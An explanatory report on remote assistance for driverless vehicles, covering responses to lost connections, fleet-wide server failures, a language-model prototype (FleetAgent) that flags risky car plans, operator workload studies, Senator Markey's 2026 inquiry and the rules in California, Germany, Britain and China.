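A company may want a disconnected car to stop even when the car can still drive safely by itself. In its letter to Markey, Motional gives two reasons for bringing a car to a safe state when it loses its connection, "an abundance of caution" and the need to "maintain situational awareness of fleet operations". If a car keeps driving when staff can't track it, they can't send help to it or tell the police where it is. Cruise could do neither for 20 minutes in May 2022.

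This reason justifies ending the trip soon, but not stopping in the middle of a road. A car at the kerb is as easy to find as one in a traffic lane, and easier to reach.

### Stop, pull over or finish the trip

A company can have a disconnected car do one of three things.

| Response | What it requires of the car | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Working brakes | Other vehicles hit the car or cannot get past |
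| Drive to a safe place | Working sensors and somewhere to stop | The car finds no space |
| Finish the trip | A complete route that stays within its ODD | The car gets stuck, or misses a new closure |

Stopping immediately when the connection fails makes sense if the car has also lost the ability to drive. If only the connection has failed, stopping creates a new hazard and lets anyone who can jam the car's signal halt it in traffic.

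Most of the companies that answered Markey describe something closer to the second response. Motional's ADS moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and comes to a controlled stop that suits the road. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Aurora's trucks can pull off the freeway. Interiano also mentions planning for "continued operation" during network disruptions, but doesn't specify whether the truck would switch to another network or drive without one. Nuro's "safe state" could mean a parking space or a traffic lane.

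Finishing the trip would suit the rider best, and for a short trip it may be reasonable. Suppose an ADS needs human help once every 50 miles on average (an invented figure). A taxi that loses contact two miles from its destination then has about a 4% chance of needing help before it arrives. Pulling over within a fifth of a mile cuts that to 0.4%. A truck with 500 miles to go would almost certainly need help, so it should leave the freeway at the next suitable exit.

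The calculation assumes that losing the connection and needing help are unrelated, but often they are not. A power cut can knock out mobile phone masts and traffic signals at the same time. A car that normally needs an agent to confirm a dark signal would then meet several of them with no way to reach an agent. Floods and earthquakes can cause the same problem. A company that lets its cars finish trips offline should therefore make them end those trips early if conditions look unusual.

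Connections also drop for a few seconds and come back. At 25 mph a car travels about 335 metres in 30 seconds, usually far enough to clear a junction and reach a side street. If it uses that time to look for a place to stop while trying to reconnect, it loses very little, and many interruptions will end before it has parked.

### When every car follows the same rule

Suppose that each of 1,000 cars loses contact for ten minutes a month and stops until the link returns. If the causes are unrelated, such as a weak signal on one street, the average number of cars stopped at any moment is

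1,000 × 10 ÷ 43,200 = 0.23,

because a 30-day month has 43,200 minutes. Most of the time no car is stopped, and there is seldom more than one. Other drivers go round it.

If instead one server failure a month causes all the lost connections, each car still loses contact for ten minutes a month, but all 1,000 are stopped during the same ten minutes. An engineer who measured the cars one by one would get the same results in both cases, as would a regulator who asked only how often a car loses its connection and whether it then stops safely.

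Stopped cars also make each other more disruptive. A bus can usually steer round one stopped Cruise car, but not if another has closed the gap behind it. The first few disconnected cars on a street may take the only parking spaces, leaving none for later ones. A car programmed to finish its trip will also be stuck if the car in front is programmed to stop.

If the cars do not restart by themselves, staff have to fetch them. If each car takes a crew 15 minutes, 20 crews need at least 75 minutes to recover 100 cars and more than 12 hours to recover 1,000. The traffic jam would also slow the crews. If the servers come back first, hundreds of cars may request help at once, and the agents then face a queue like the one in the San Francisco power cut.

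A car that loses its connection cannot detect whether other cars have lost theirs too. The servers can prepare for this while they still work, because they track every car's location. Every few minutes, they could send each car its own place to go if it loses contact, so that twenty cars on one street would not look for the same two parking spaces. The places would sometimes be full, and the ADS would then have to find another, but the cars would at least start by heading to different places.

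### Backup networks and separate servers

In its letter, Nuro mentions "multiple backups to maintain a stable connection". Backup networks protect very well against network failures. If a mobile network is unavailable 0.1% of the time, a car that relies on it alone is cut off for nearly nine hours a year. With a second, independent network that is equally reliable, both would be down together for about 32 seconds a year. Real networks may share masts, cables or a power supply, so the benefit would be smaller.

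A second network might have kept the cars in North Beach moving, but it would not have helped in June 2022, when Cruise's cars lost contact with a server. If the servers are down for an hour a year, the cars are cut off for at least that long, however many networks they can use. Spare remote assistance centres, such as those of Waymo and Zoox, do not help either if they all depend on the same failed server.

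A company can limit the effect of a server failure by dividing its fleet among several independent groups of servers. With four groups, one failure disconnects a quarter of the cars. The company should expect more small failures, because it has more servers that can fail, but fewer large ones. This tradeoff is worthwhile because 25 stopped cars cause much less than a quarter of the disruption that 100 would, as traffic can still get round them.

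The effect of a server failure also depends on how the company divides its cars among groups of servers. If each group handles one city, a failure can stop every car in that city but doesn't affect the others. If each neighbourhood's cars were split among several groups, the failure of one group would leave most of them working. However, the servers would have to share information to match riders with nearby cars, and the more they share, the more easily one fault can spread to all of them.

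Separate servers that run the same software can also fail for the same reason at the same time. Companies in many industries guard against this by releasing new software to a few machines first, then to the rest if nothing goes wrong. The letters to Markey do not describe such a policy for the servers. Waymo did take twelve days to install its school bus fix in November 2025, which suggests that it does not update every car at once.

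A small first stage can miss a rare fault. If a new version fails once in 1,000 hours of driving on average, ten cars driving for 24 hours have only a 21% chance of revealing the fault, while a hundred cars have a 91% chance. Some server faults appear only under the load of the full fleet, so the company also needs a quick way to return to the old version. When an update repairs something dangerous, as the school bus fix did, staging leaves some cars driving with the old fault for longer. A company might reasonably restrict those cars until they are updated.

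### Who can give the fleet orders

The connection that lets staff help a car could also let an intruder interfere with it. The possible harm depends on which remote commands the car accepts. Rejecting remote steering and braking commands, as Aurora says its trucks do, keeps an intruder from driving the vehicle. But an intruder who could change destinations or close roads to the fleet might still cause a great deal of disruption.

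Authentication, meaning proof of who sent a message, is the first defence. May Mobility requires the vehicle and the program contacting it to prove their identities to each other with digital certificates. Waymo's agents must log in on a company computer with a physical security device. Zoox sends its data over a private wireless network that only its own approved devices can join.

These measures do not stop someone who steals a valid login, or an employee who misuses one. Waymo limits what each account can do, which contains the damage in such cases. Motional also divides duties so that nobody has more access than the job requires. By the same reasoning, an agent who advises one car at a time should not be able to send a command to the whole fleet.

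The car's own checks add another layer of protection, but an ADS that would reject a dangerous path is much less likely to reject an order to pull over or return to the depot, since either is normally cautious. If an intruder sent that order to every car at once, each might carry it out safely and the fleet could still block a city. No single car could detect the problem, but the servers could guard against it by limiting how many cars one person can redirect without a colleague's approval. California's area-clearance orders, which have a two-minute limit, would need a faster procedure.

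Tighter security can also disconnect a fleet by accident. If a company forgets to renew a certificate that all its cars rely on, the cars will reject genuine messages as well as false ones, and those programmed to stop when they lose contact will stop. Giving groups of cars certificates with different expiry dates would at least keep them from all stopping at once.

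## Software that picks which car needs a human: the FleetAgent experiment

Waymo's remote agents look at a car only after its automated driving system (ADS) requests help. If the ADS makes a mistake without detecting it, the car gets no help, even with a working connection and enough staff. Server software could catch some of these mistakes by checking every car's plans and alerting an agent when one looks dangerous. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Purdue University and Toyota InfoTech Labs. The researchers tested it on recorded driving, not on a working fleet.

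### What the car sends

Each car sends FleetAgent a message of about 40 kilobytes that contains no images. The message represents lane dividers, road edges and crossings as lines. It also gives the position, heading and predicted path of each road user the car has detected, and the car's own planned path. The ADS typically computes all of this anyway.

FleetAgent returns a short description of the scene, an explanation of what the car is doing, a judgement of its plan and an urgency score from 0 to 10. A plan that is safe and efficient should score 0, one that is safe but inefficient 5, and one that poses an immediate danger 10. The text is for an operator who has just been handling another car and must understand a new scene quickly. Any advice to the car would still go through the company's existing tools.

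The prototype uses Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images as well as text. Writing the message out as text often takes more than 10,000 tokens, the word fragments such models process, which makes the model slow and fills its memory. Peng and colleagues therefore added a component, VecFormer, that converts each line or path into a single list of numbers the model can treat like one token. VecFormer then scores how relevant each item i is to the car's plan:

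relevance of i = (Q × plan) · (K × item i) ÷ √d.

Here Q and K are tables of weights learned in training, the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and d is the length of those lists. Only a fixed number of the highest-scoring items reach the language model. This cut the number of tokens describing the scene by 43.7% and made the model 14.8% faster, with little change in accuracy. But on a crowded street, a fixed limit could exclude a pedestrian who matters, so Peng and colleagues suggest varying the limit with the scene.

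For each scene, the model needs about 1.2 gigabytes of working memory, compared with 20.5 for the text version. The experiment's 40-gigabyte processor therefore has room for about 18 cars at a time instead of one.

The FleetAgent paper reports that the messages are 625 times smaller than camera images. Its image figure, about 25 megabytes, matches six uncompressed pictures of 1,600 by 900 pixels. A company would compress its video, so the real saving would be much smaller.

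FleetAgent takes 4.4 seconds on average to respond, and sending the message over a public 5G network adds at most 0.2 seconds. A car at 25 mph travels about 50 metres in that time. The score therefore comes too late to prevent most collisions, but it could still alert an agent to a car that is stuck or heading towards a closed road.

### Which mistakes it could catch

FleetAgent can check a car's decisions but has no independent information about the road. If a car detects an approaching lorry but plans to pull out in front of it, the car's message contains both paths, so FleetAgent can find the conflict. If the car fails to detect the lorry, the message leaves it out and the same plan looks safe.

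The message, as Peng and colleagues describe it, also has no field for the colour of a traffic light or the signals on a school bus. FleetAgent would probably not have caught the wrong answer in Austin, because a plan to drive past a stationary bus in a clear lane looks reasonable if the message leaves out the bus's stop arms. Adding a compressed camera image might help with such cases, but it would make the message larger.

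### Making bad plans to learn from

To train FleetAgent, Peng and colleagues needed examples of bad plans, which are rare in recordings of human drivers. They took scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, and sorted the drivers' paths into 15 groups, such as going straight while speeding up. For some scenes, they replaced the driver's real path with one from another group. For example, a car that had followed another at a steady speed might instead accelerate into it.

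Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, drafted a response and an urgency score for each example. Human annotators then corrected the errors and adjusted the scores. The dataset, VecEval, has 12,754 training examples and 1,982 test examples. Subtracting the human-driven examples leaves 1,244 substituted plans for training and 289 for testing.

Training had three stages. VecFormer first learned to fill in missing points in lines and paths. The model then learned to describe those lines and paths in short, fixed phrases, and finally it learned from the checked responses.

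Swapping paths produces plans that a car could physically follow, but they may not resemble the mistakes an ADS makes. An ADS that misreads cones might plan a smooth path into a closed lane. FleetAgent's results on VecEval are weak evidence of how it would handle such a mistake.

### Fewer failures, on an unusual measure

Peng and colleagues count a score as a failure if it is any amount below the human score or more than two points above it. They are stricter about low scores because missing a dangerous car usually does more harm than an unnecessary check.

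| System | Input | Urgency failures | Explanations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FleetAgent | Compact message | 12.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Text | 15.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Camera images | 15.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | Text | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 16.0% | 78.6% |

The last column shows how often an automated judge accepted the written response. Gemini's high figure is unsurprising, since it drafted the reference answers. The judge rejected 44% of FleetAgent's responses, so an operator could not safely rely on its explanations without looking at the scene.

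The paper's headline result is that FleetAgent had 19.9% fewer urgency failures than Qwen2.5-VL using text, a drop of three percentage points, or about 60 examples in the test set. The difference from GPT-4o is about 30 examples, which could be chance. FleetAgent also had the advantage of being trained on VecEval, and Peng and colleagues say that their comparison with general-purpose models was not controlled.

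The failure rate is a poor measure of how useful the software would be to a fleet manager. If the human score is 10, a software score of 9 counts as a failure, just as a 0 does, although an operator would probably respond to the 9. The rate also combines missed dangers with false alarms, so a system that mostly misses dangers could have the same rate as one that mostly raises false alarms.

A system could do fairly well without detecting anything. If the annotators gave every human-driven plan a 0 and every substituted plan a higher score, a program that always output 0 would fail on only 289 of the 1,982 examples, or 14.6%, which is better than Gemini's result. The true scores are surely more varied, but the paper doesn't publish their distribution, so it is hard to tell how much better FleetAgent is than such a program.

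### Sixty false alarms a minute

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. In an invented example, a company has 3,000 cars, and in any given minute 1 in 1,000 needs attention it has not requested. The monitoring software detects 95% of these cars and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| Each minute | Cars | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Need attention | 3 | 2.85 |
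| Do not need attention | 2,997 | 59.94 |
| Total | 3,000 | 62.79 |

Only 4.5% of the alarms are real. If an agent needs half a minute to check each one, about 31 agents are busy at any time, and 30 of them are looking at cars with nothing wrong. The software misses about nine of the 180 cars that need attention each hour, but without it the company would miss all of them.

Improving the detection rate from 95% to 100% would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Half the alarms would be real only if the software flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the cars that are fine. Raising the urgency score needed for an alarm would reduce false alarms, but the software would then miss more real problems.

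The company could also wait for two alarms in consecutive minutes. If false alarms occurred at random, this would leave only about one a minute, alongside 2.7 real ones, but a scene that triggers a false alarm will often trigger another a minute later. The wait is acceptable for a car stuck at the kerb, but not for one approaching a closed lane.

A company could measure all this safely by running the software on its live fleet without showing the alarms to agents. Reviewers could later check a sample of cars, including some the software had not flagged, to count misses and false alarms. Peng and colleagues had no access to a live teleoperation system. They list as future work studies with human operators and tests in which the software's output affects what happens next.

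### How many cars can one person follow?

In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Bogg and Birrell of Coventry University had 24 people watch three, five, seven and nine simulated cars at a time, for 15 minutes each. The participants only had to notice which cars needed help and pass them to someone else. Their situational awareness was best with five cars, and they monitored best with five to seven. With three, they tended to interfere by passing on cars that could have continued alone.

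Each car displayed a message explaining why it had stopped. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, found that participants intervened 92% of the time when a car requested help and held back 94% of the time when it did not. Some of the cars that made no request were stuck, so holding back was not always right. People who follow the messages this closely may not reliably notice when a car is confident but wrong.

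A coloured border also normally warned participants when a car had been stationary for ten seconds. Without it, participants intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems. The warning seems to have reassured participants that the car's software had detected the delay. A low urgency score from FleetAgent could reassure an operator in the same way, even when the score is wrong.

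Cars in the experiment needed help far more often than cars in a commercial fleet should. Each car needed a decision about once every ten minutes, so someone watching nine cars had nearly one a minute. In the example of 3,000 cars, the same person would wait almost two hours between real problems. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* warns that too little work can make an operator less vigilant, and a 15-minute trial is too short to test for this.

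Handling requests for help is harder than watching cars. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people to guide simulated cars through motorway roadworks, with one to four cars requesting help at once. Participants had two minutes to handle all the requests. On a 20-point scale, they rated their workload at 5.5 on average with one request and 9.5 with four. With more requests, they also missed more of them and left cars waiting longer.

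Participants reported the lowest workload when they guided the cars by choosing between paths suggested by the software. They rated it at 6.1, compared with 8.0 when they clicked a series of points and 9.7 when they drew the path with a mouse. Choosing a suggested path also kept the cars closest to the middle of their lanes. But the experiment did not test whether people notice a bad suggestion, and it left out signal delay. The participants were 24 years old on average and had no experience of remote operation, so trained agents might cope better.

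These results suggest that software should send a human agent one car at a time and give its reasons in a sentence or two. Coventry University reports that operators in its study found clear messages useful but were distracted when there were too many. FleetAgent's description, explanation and judgement could easily be too much text if the agent has to read all three for every false alarm.

### Learning from the agents' answers

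Software can also reduce the agents' work by learning from their decisions. Motional, whose agents approve or replace plans proposed by the ADS, told Markey that the reviewed plans, combined with data from the car, "can become high-confidence training data". The company hopes its cars will then need less help, and one agent's answer could improve how every car in the fleet drives.

Motional doesn't say how much the agents' answers contributed to the fall in requests about stationary obstacles, from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% in 2026. Those percentages also fit very different totals. Suppose there were 1,000 interactions in one month of 2022:

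| | Stationary obstacles | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2026, if the total fell | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| 2026, if the total stayed the same | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| 2026, if the total rose | 900 | 14,100 | 15,000 |

Obstacles make up 6% of the total in every 2026 row. In the last row, the cars need help with obstacles as often as before, and with everything else far more often. That is unlikely, but ruling it out would require the number of interactions per mile for each type of problem.

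Software that learns from agents' answers can also learn their mistakes. Suppose agents answer 10,000 questions about school buses and get 100 wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, the correct answers should outweigh them. But if 80 of the errors come from 100 buses with a type of lamp that looks dark on camera, the software would probably learn that buses with this lamp have their signals off. It might then become confident enough to stop requesting help, and every car in the fleet could pass such a bus without consulting an agent.

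Checking whether the car got through safely would not remove these errors from the training data. Nobody was hurt in Austin, so a program that checked only for collisions would have recorded the agent's "No" as a success. The car's later video would be a better check, since the stop arms were still out as the car passed. A second reviewer with more time and the full recording could correct the answer before any software was trained on it.

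Training on requests has another limitation, because a car that makes a mistake with high confidence never sends one. These mistakes are missing from the data unless a passenger, a camera on a bus or monitoring software reports them. Even false alarms from a system like FleetAgent would have some value, because each one an agent checks adds an example the car did not select.

### Answers without an agent

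The next step would be for server software to answer the car's questions itself. None of the seven companies' letters to Markey describes this. Tesla's software assigns requests to operators, but people still handle them. Shi and colleagues mention an automated remote operator only as a future possibility. SAE's definition of remote assistance requires a human, so software that did this work would fall outside that definition and any rules that use the same wording.

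A program that could answer hundreds of cars at once might have prevented the queue of requests in San Francisco. But it would be worth consulting only if it had something the car lacks, such as a larger model, reports from other cars or a record of road closures. If it has only the same pictures and similar training, it will probably be uncertain about the same scenes. It could also mislead every car at once, as a wrong blackout marker could.

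A cautious company could let the software tell a car to keep waiting but require a person to approve any instruction to go. That would limit the danger from a wrong answer, but it would do little to shorten the queue in a blackout, when most of the cars in it are waiting for permission to go.

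## Who oversees remote operations: the Senate inquiry and four legal systems

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions to seven companies that run or are developing driverless vehicles in the United States. He wanted to know how often their vehicles get help, who gives it and from where, and what happens when the connection fails. All seven replied. On 31 March the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey released a report with five main findings:

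- No company would disclose how often remote staff help its vehicles.
- Only Waymo uses remote staff overseas.
- Only at Waymo does a substantial share of the remote staff lack a US driving licence.
- Signal delays vary between companies, and each company sets its own limit.
- Every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, which the Austin school bus case casts doubt on.

The last finding is too broad, because Tesla's letter contains no such claim.

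Markey's office also writes that the public knew little about remote assistance before the inquiry. The companies had publicly explained how it works but had not said how much of it their vehicles need. Interiano points out that Aurora has discussed it publicly since 2019 and briefed Markey's staff in October 2025, and Waymo's explanatory videos date from 2024.

### What a help rate would reveal

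Markey's office argues that cars which often need human guidance are less autonomous than their makers claim, so the public should know how often they need it. The companies withheld this rate for various reasons. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes quickly and that, without a standard definition, companies' figures "aren't comparable and could be misleading". Tesla cited trade secrets, and Nuro cited confidentiality, security and privacy. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies.

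Waymo gave the fullest argument for not disclosing how often its vehicles request help. Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, wrote that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well the automated driving system performs, because the system resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. He added that competitors could learn from the figures how Waymo's engineering is progressing and how the company plans to grow.

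McNamara is right about raw requests, but in the same question Markey also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would exclude every request the car resolved alone, and Waymo withheld it too.

The California DMV has already dealt with a similar problem. It used to make companies report every "disengagement", meaning each time a test car left autonomous mode, even when a cautious test driver had taken over for no pressing reason. Companies objected that this count was too crude, and the DMV agreed. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that it dropped these reports because they gave little insight into safety. It now requires reports on a narrower set of events, system failures that make a test driver take over.

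The same could work for remote assistance. These invented figures compare two companies over 100,000 miles each:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 1,000 | 200 |
| Resolved by the car before an answer | 900 | 20 |
| Answers that confirmed the car's plan | 80 | 60 |
| Answers that changed the car's plan | 20 | 120 |
| Wrong answers found on review | 1 | 4 |
| Waits of more than two minutes | 30 | 5 |

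Company A's cars made five times as many requests for help as company B's, but that may overstate how much more help they need, because agents changed the plans of B's cars six times as often. B's agents also gave a higher share of wrong answers. Company A's weakness is long waits. Its count of these has to include requests the car eventually resolved alone, because a car that takes three minutes to work out the answer still blocks the lane during that time.

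Companies need to report the times an agent confirms a car's plan separately from the times an agent changes it. In the San Francisco power cut, many Waymos already had a plan for crossing junctions where the traffic lights were out and were waiting for an agent to approve it. A company that reported only changed plans could have reported very little human help that evening, although its cars were stuck without it.

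Wrong answers are the hardest to count, because somebody has to check the agents' work against the full recording. If agents are wrong once in 1,000 answers, a review of 1,000 random answers has a 37% chance of finding no errors, and a review of 3,000 has a 5% chance. Companies could review every answer about school buses, traffic signals and emergency scenes, where a mistake is most dangerous, and sample the rest.

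Publishing these figures could encourage companies to lower their help rates by setting their cars to ask for help less often, a risk that Markey's office does not discuss. Some of the lost requests would have been unnecessary, but others would have prevented a mistake. Regulators would therefore have to read the help rate alongside crashes and traffic violations, and should not reward a company for a low help rate alone.

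The trade-secret argument is weaker for yearly totals than for detailed logs. A rival would learn little about Waymo's software from the number of times a remote assistant's answer changed a vehicle's plan last year. It could learn more about a company with only a few vehicles in one city, so a regulator might exempt companies below a certain mileage from publication. May Mobility's complaint that standards are missing is a good reason for the regulator to define what companies must count. Compiling the totals should not be a great burden for Waymo, which already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

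### Overseas staff and foreign licences

Markey's office objects to Waymo's Philippine centres because distance adds delay, foreign law may govern the centres' security and data, and a Philippine driving licence does not prove that its holder knows American traffic rules.

Delay is the weakest of these concerns, because it matters little to a car that is already standing still. The concern about foreign law is more serious. Waymo oversees its Philippine agents through vendors and also supervises them directly. An American regulator can demand Waymo's logs, but it would find it harder to question a vendor's employee in another country about what they saw on their screen. Keeping the work in the United States makes such interviews easier but doesn't guarantee them. After the Cruise crash, the company's own investigators failed to interview either of the two contractors in Arizona whose accounts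 they wanted to check.

On licences, Waymo replies that the agents learn the road rules of the cities they serve and must keep a clean record. An American licence doesn't guarantee that an agent knows those rules either, because each state tests its own, and an agent in Michigan may never have taken a test on Texas law. It would make more sense to test every agent, wherever she works, on the signs, signals and laws of each city whose cars she assists.

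A licence also shows that the agent has passed a practical driving test, and it gives the employer a record to check, which is the reason Interiano gives for Aurora's requirement. Waymo checks the records of its Philippine agents too, but outsiders can't easily tell how complete those records are.

Waymo limits the risk by reserving its most complex and urgent work for agents in the United States. This depends on the company correctly judging which requests are simple. The question about the Austin school bus needed only a one-word answer, but the wrong answer, given by an agent in Michigan, was more dangerous than many mistakes in drawing a path.

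Overseas staff can also cover the American night during their normal waking hours. When it is 2 a.m. in San Francisco in winter, it is 6 p.m. in the Philippines. A ban would push more of that work onto night shifts, which lead to mistakes of their own.

### What Markey asked of Washington

On the day the report came out, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. His letter is milder than the report. In it, he accepts that remote staff are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard. NHTSA's November review of Waymo's school bus remedy is much narrower than the investigation he requested, covering only one company and one kind of violation.

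Axios reported that Markey was also working on a bill to impose enforceable rules on remote assistance. Congress would have to decide who should apply them. NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states license drivers, but remote agents don't fall clearly under either system.

Markey's office concludes that no federal standards govern these operations. That is true of the industry as a whole, but Zoox's letter describes an exception. NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxis from some vehicle standards, and the exemption expressly permits remote assistance, with conditions on training and reporting. The agency can therefore set terms for remote staff when a company needs its permission. Cars with ordinary controls and a driver's seat, such as Waymo's Jaguars, generally need no such exemption.

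### California: stricter rules for driving than for advising

The rules that California adopted in April 2026 also cover the people who help the cars. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* makes companies in commercial service follow the same requirements for remote staff as companies that are still testing. Those requirements appear in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the January draft, which was the last version the department put out for comment. The draft treats the two roles very differently:

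| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Right class for the vehicle, held for three years | Valid licence |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Fatigue | Company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk | No requirement |
| Training | Certification for each task | Certification for each type of request |
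| Personal permit | Required | Apparently dropped |

The last entry is uncertain. The January draft seems to delete an earlier requirement that assistants hold personal permits, but the California DMV announced in April that the rules included permitting for both roles.

The DMV took its definitions of the two roles from SAE International after companies complained that its earlier wording did not match industry standards. The dispute over whether an agent like the one in Michigan shares in the driving therefore affects which rules would apply to her. If she only assists, the draft doesn't require a clean driving record or a plan for managing her fatigue. A remote driver of a heavy truck must also follow the limits on truck drivers' working hours. The draft doesn't apply those limits to an assistant, even one who works 12-hour shifts.

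California does not require remote staff to work in the United States. Its draft rules make the company record which jurisdiction issued an assistant's driving licence, but the licence doesn't have to be American. The rules apply to vehicles on California's roads, so they cover an agent in the Philippines who advises a car in San Francisco. The rules don't seem to cover Tesla's operators in Palo Alto, California, when they support cars in Austin, even though those operators can drive the cars remotely.

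The rules set no maximum number of cars per assistant. A company must describe how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants it needs. This suits a service in which assistants answer requests from any car, but its effectiveness depends on how well the DMV reviews the company's plan. A plan based on an average day would have looked adequate until the San Francisco power cut.

A company must certify that it continuously monitors each car and its connection, using a redundant network. It must also describe what the car does if the connection fails, but the rules do not prescribe one response. For a Level 4 car, the company must explain how the car can stop safely after its ADS fails, including, where practicable, at a safe distance from moving traffic.

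### What California records, and who pays

Each car in commercial service must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep it for three years. This minimum would have missed important evidence in earlier cases. Cruise's car began dragging the woman almost two seconds after hitting her, which is outside the required period. In Austin, the Waymo that passed the school bus hit nobody, so the rule would not have applied. The rule also covers only the car's sensors, so a record of the agent's question and answer would have to come from the company's own logs.

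Companies must separately report collisions, miles travelled, hard braking, system failures and immobilisations, but none of these measures how often cars get remote help. If an agent gives good advice in five seconds, or bad advice that leads to neither a crash nor a long stop, the company may have nothing to report.

Police can now issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV can respond to safety problems by limiting a company's fleet size or restricting where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. Before starting commercial service, a company must also show that it can pay the $5 million set by state law for injuries and damage its cars cause, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. This requirement does not determine who was at fault. If a car crashes after a vendor's agent misreads a traffic light, the company, the vendor and their insurers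 may still argue in court over who should pay.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to let driverless vehicles operate in approved areas under a "technical supervisor". This is a person who can deactivate the vehicle from elsewhere and approve manoeuvres. The Act sets out a procedure for a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry:

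1. The vehicle puts itself into a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them.
3. The supervisor decides whether to approve one.
4. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people.

This resembles Motional's design, but here the law requires it. The final step has the same weakness as a Waymo vehicle's ability to reject advice, because the vehicle can protect only people it has detected.

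A 2022 ordinance set demanding qualifications for supervisors, including an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate in a relevant field, as well as a driving licence and training. An engineer may be better at judging a damaged sensor or a braking fault, but a supervisor doesn't need a degree to recognise flashing lights on a school bus. Requiring one also makes it harder to hire enough people for a large fleet.

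The Act does not limit the number of vehicles per supervisor or specify where supervisors must sit. Its rule on lost contact is stricter than California's, because the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself when the connection breaks. The Act defines this condition as stopping in the safest place possible.

German law also requires much fuller records. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must store data on the supervisor's approvals, the quality of the connection, and commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside. This duty applies when a supervisor intervenes and after events such as crashes and near misses. The records contain much of the information Markey could not get. The federal vehicle authority can demand them, but the Act does not require the keeper to publish them.

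The keeper is liable for injuries the vehicle causes, even if not at fault, up to €10 million per event for a driverless vehicle. An injured person can therefore claim from the keeper without first proving whether the software or the technical supervisor made the mistake. The keeper must also insure the supervisor.

A separate ordinance on remote driving took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial. It permits remote driving in approved areas and treats the person at the controls as the vehicle's driver.

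### Britain's licensed operator

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead gives the main duty to a company. When a car has nobody inside who is responsible for it, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The operator must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of doing the job. A separate body, often the manufacturer, is responsible for how the car drives.

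This avoids much of the argument over whether an agent is a driver. If a Waymo stopped in a junction in London, the operator would have to deal with it whether the cause was an agent, a server or the car. The operator must detect problems as well as respond to requests, so the wording could also cover problems that no car has reported.

The Act leaves most of the detail to later regulations, including staff qualifications, the number of cars per person and the response to a lost connection. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services under separate permits from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so the operator licence is not yet in use in December 2026. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to prohibit remote driving from abroad, because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against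 a driver in another country. This advice is not binding and covers only remote driving, so it would not by itself stop an agent overseas from advising a car in Britain.

Under an earlier law, from 2018, when an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence for operators to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. Once in force, these offences could make it much riskier for an operator to refuse a request like Markey's, provided that the regulator has the power to ask for the figure.

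### China's three cars per person

China has no single national law on driverless taxis. A 2023 guide from its transport ministry allows fully driverless taxis to use remote safety officers in approved areas if the city government agrees. Each officer may look after no more than three cars and needs the professional qualification for that type of transport. Under the guide, cars should also save at least 90 seconds of data from before a crash or driving system failure.

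A ratio of one agent to three cars is easy to check but expensive. In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty. The ratio would have required 1,000 on duty, which takes at least 4,200 full-time employees to maintain around the clock. In the worked example of the San Francisco power cut, it would have provided 267 agents for 800 cars, and 160 would have been enough to answer every request at once. But on an ordinary day most of the agents would have almost nothing to do, and in the Coventry University experiment people watching only three cars tended to interfere unnecessarily.

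A city can make the guide's terms conditions for a permit, although the guide itself is not binding law. Cities also pass their own laws. Shenzhen's, in force since August 2022, makes the owner or manager of a driverless car liable when the car is at fault in a crash. The owner can then seek compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

Chinese data rules restrict where agents may work, even without a rule on remote assistance. Since 2021, companies have had to store important vehicle data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. This data includes outside video that shows faces or number plates. A foreign centre that watched live video from cars in Wuhan would therefore face a serious legal obstacle.

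### The four systems compared

| | California | Germany | Great Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must qualify | Remote drivers and assistants | Technical supervisors and remote drivers | Operating company; staff rules to follow | Remote safety officers (guidance) |
| Where staff may work | No limit | No limit in the Act | Not yet set | Data rules hinder work from abroad |
| Cars per person | No limit; company explains its staffing | No limit in the Act | Not yet set | Three (guidance) |
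| Lost contact | Company describes the car's response | Car must reach a minimal risk condition | Not yet set | National standard on safe stops from July 2027 |
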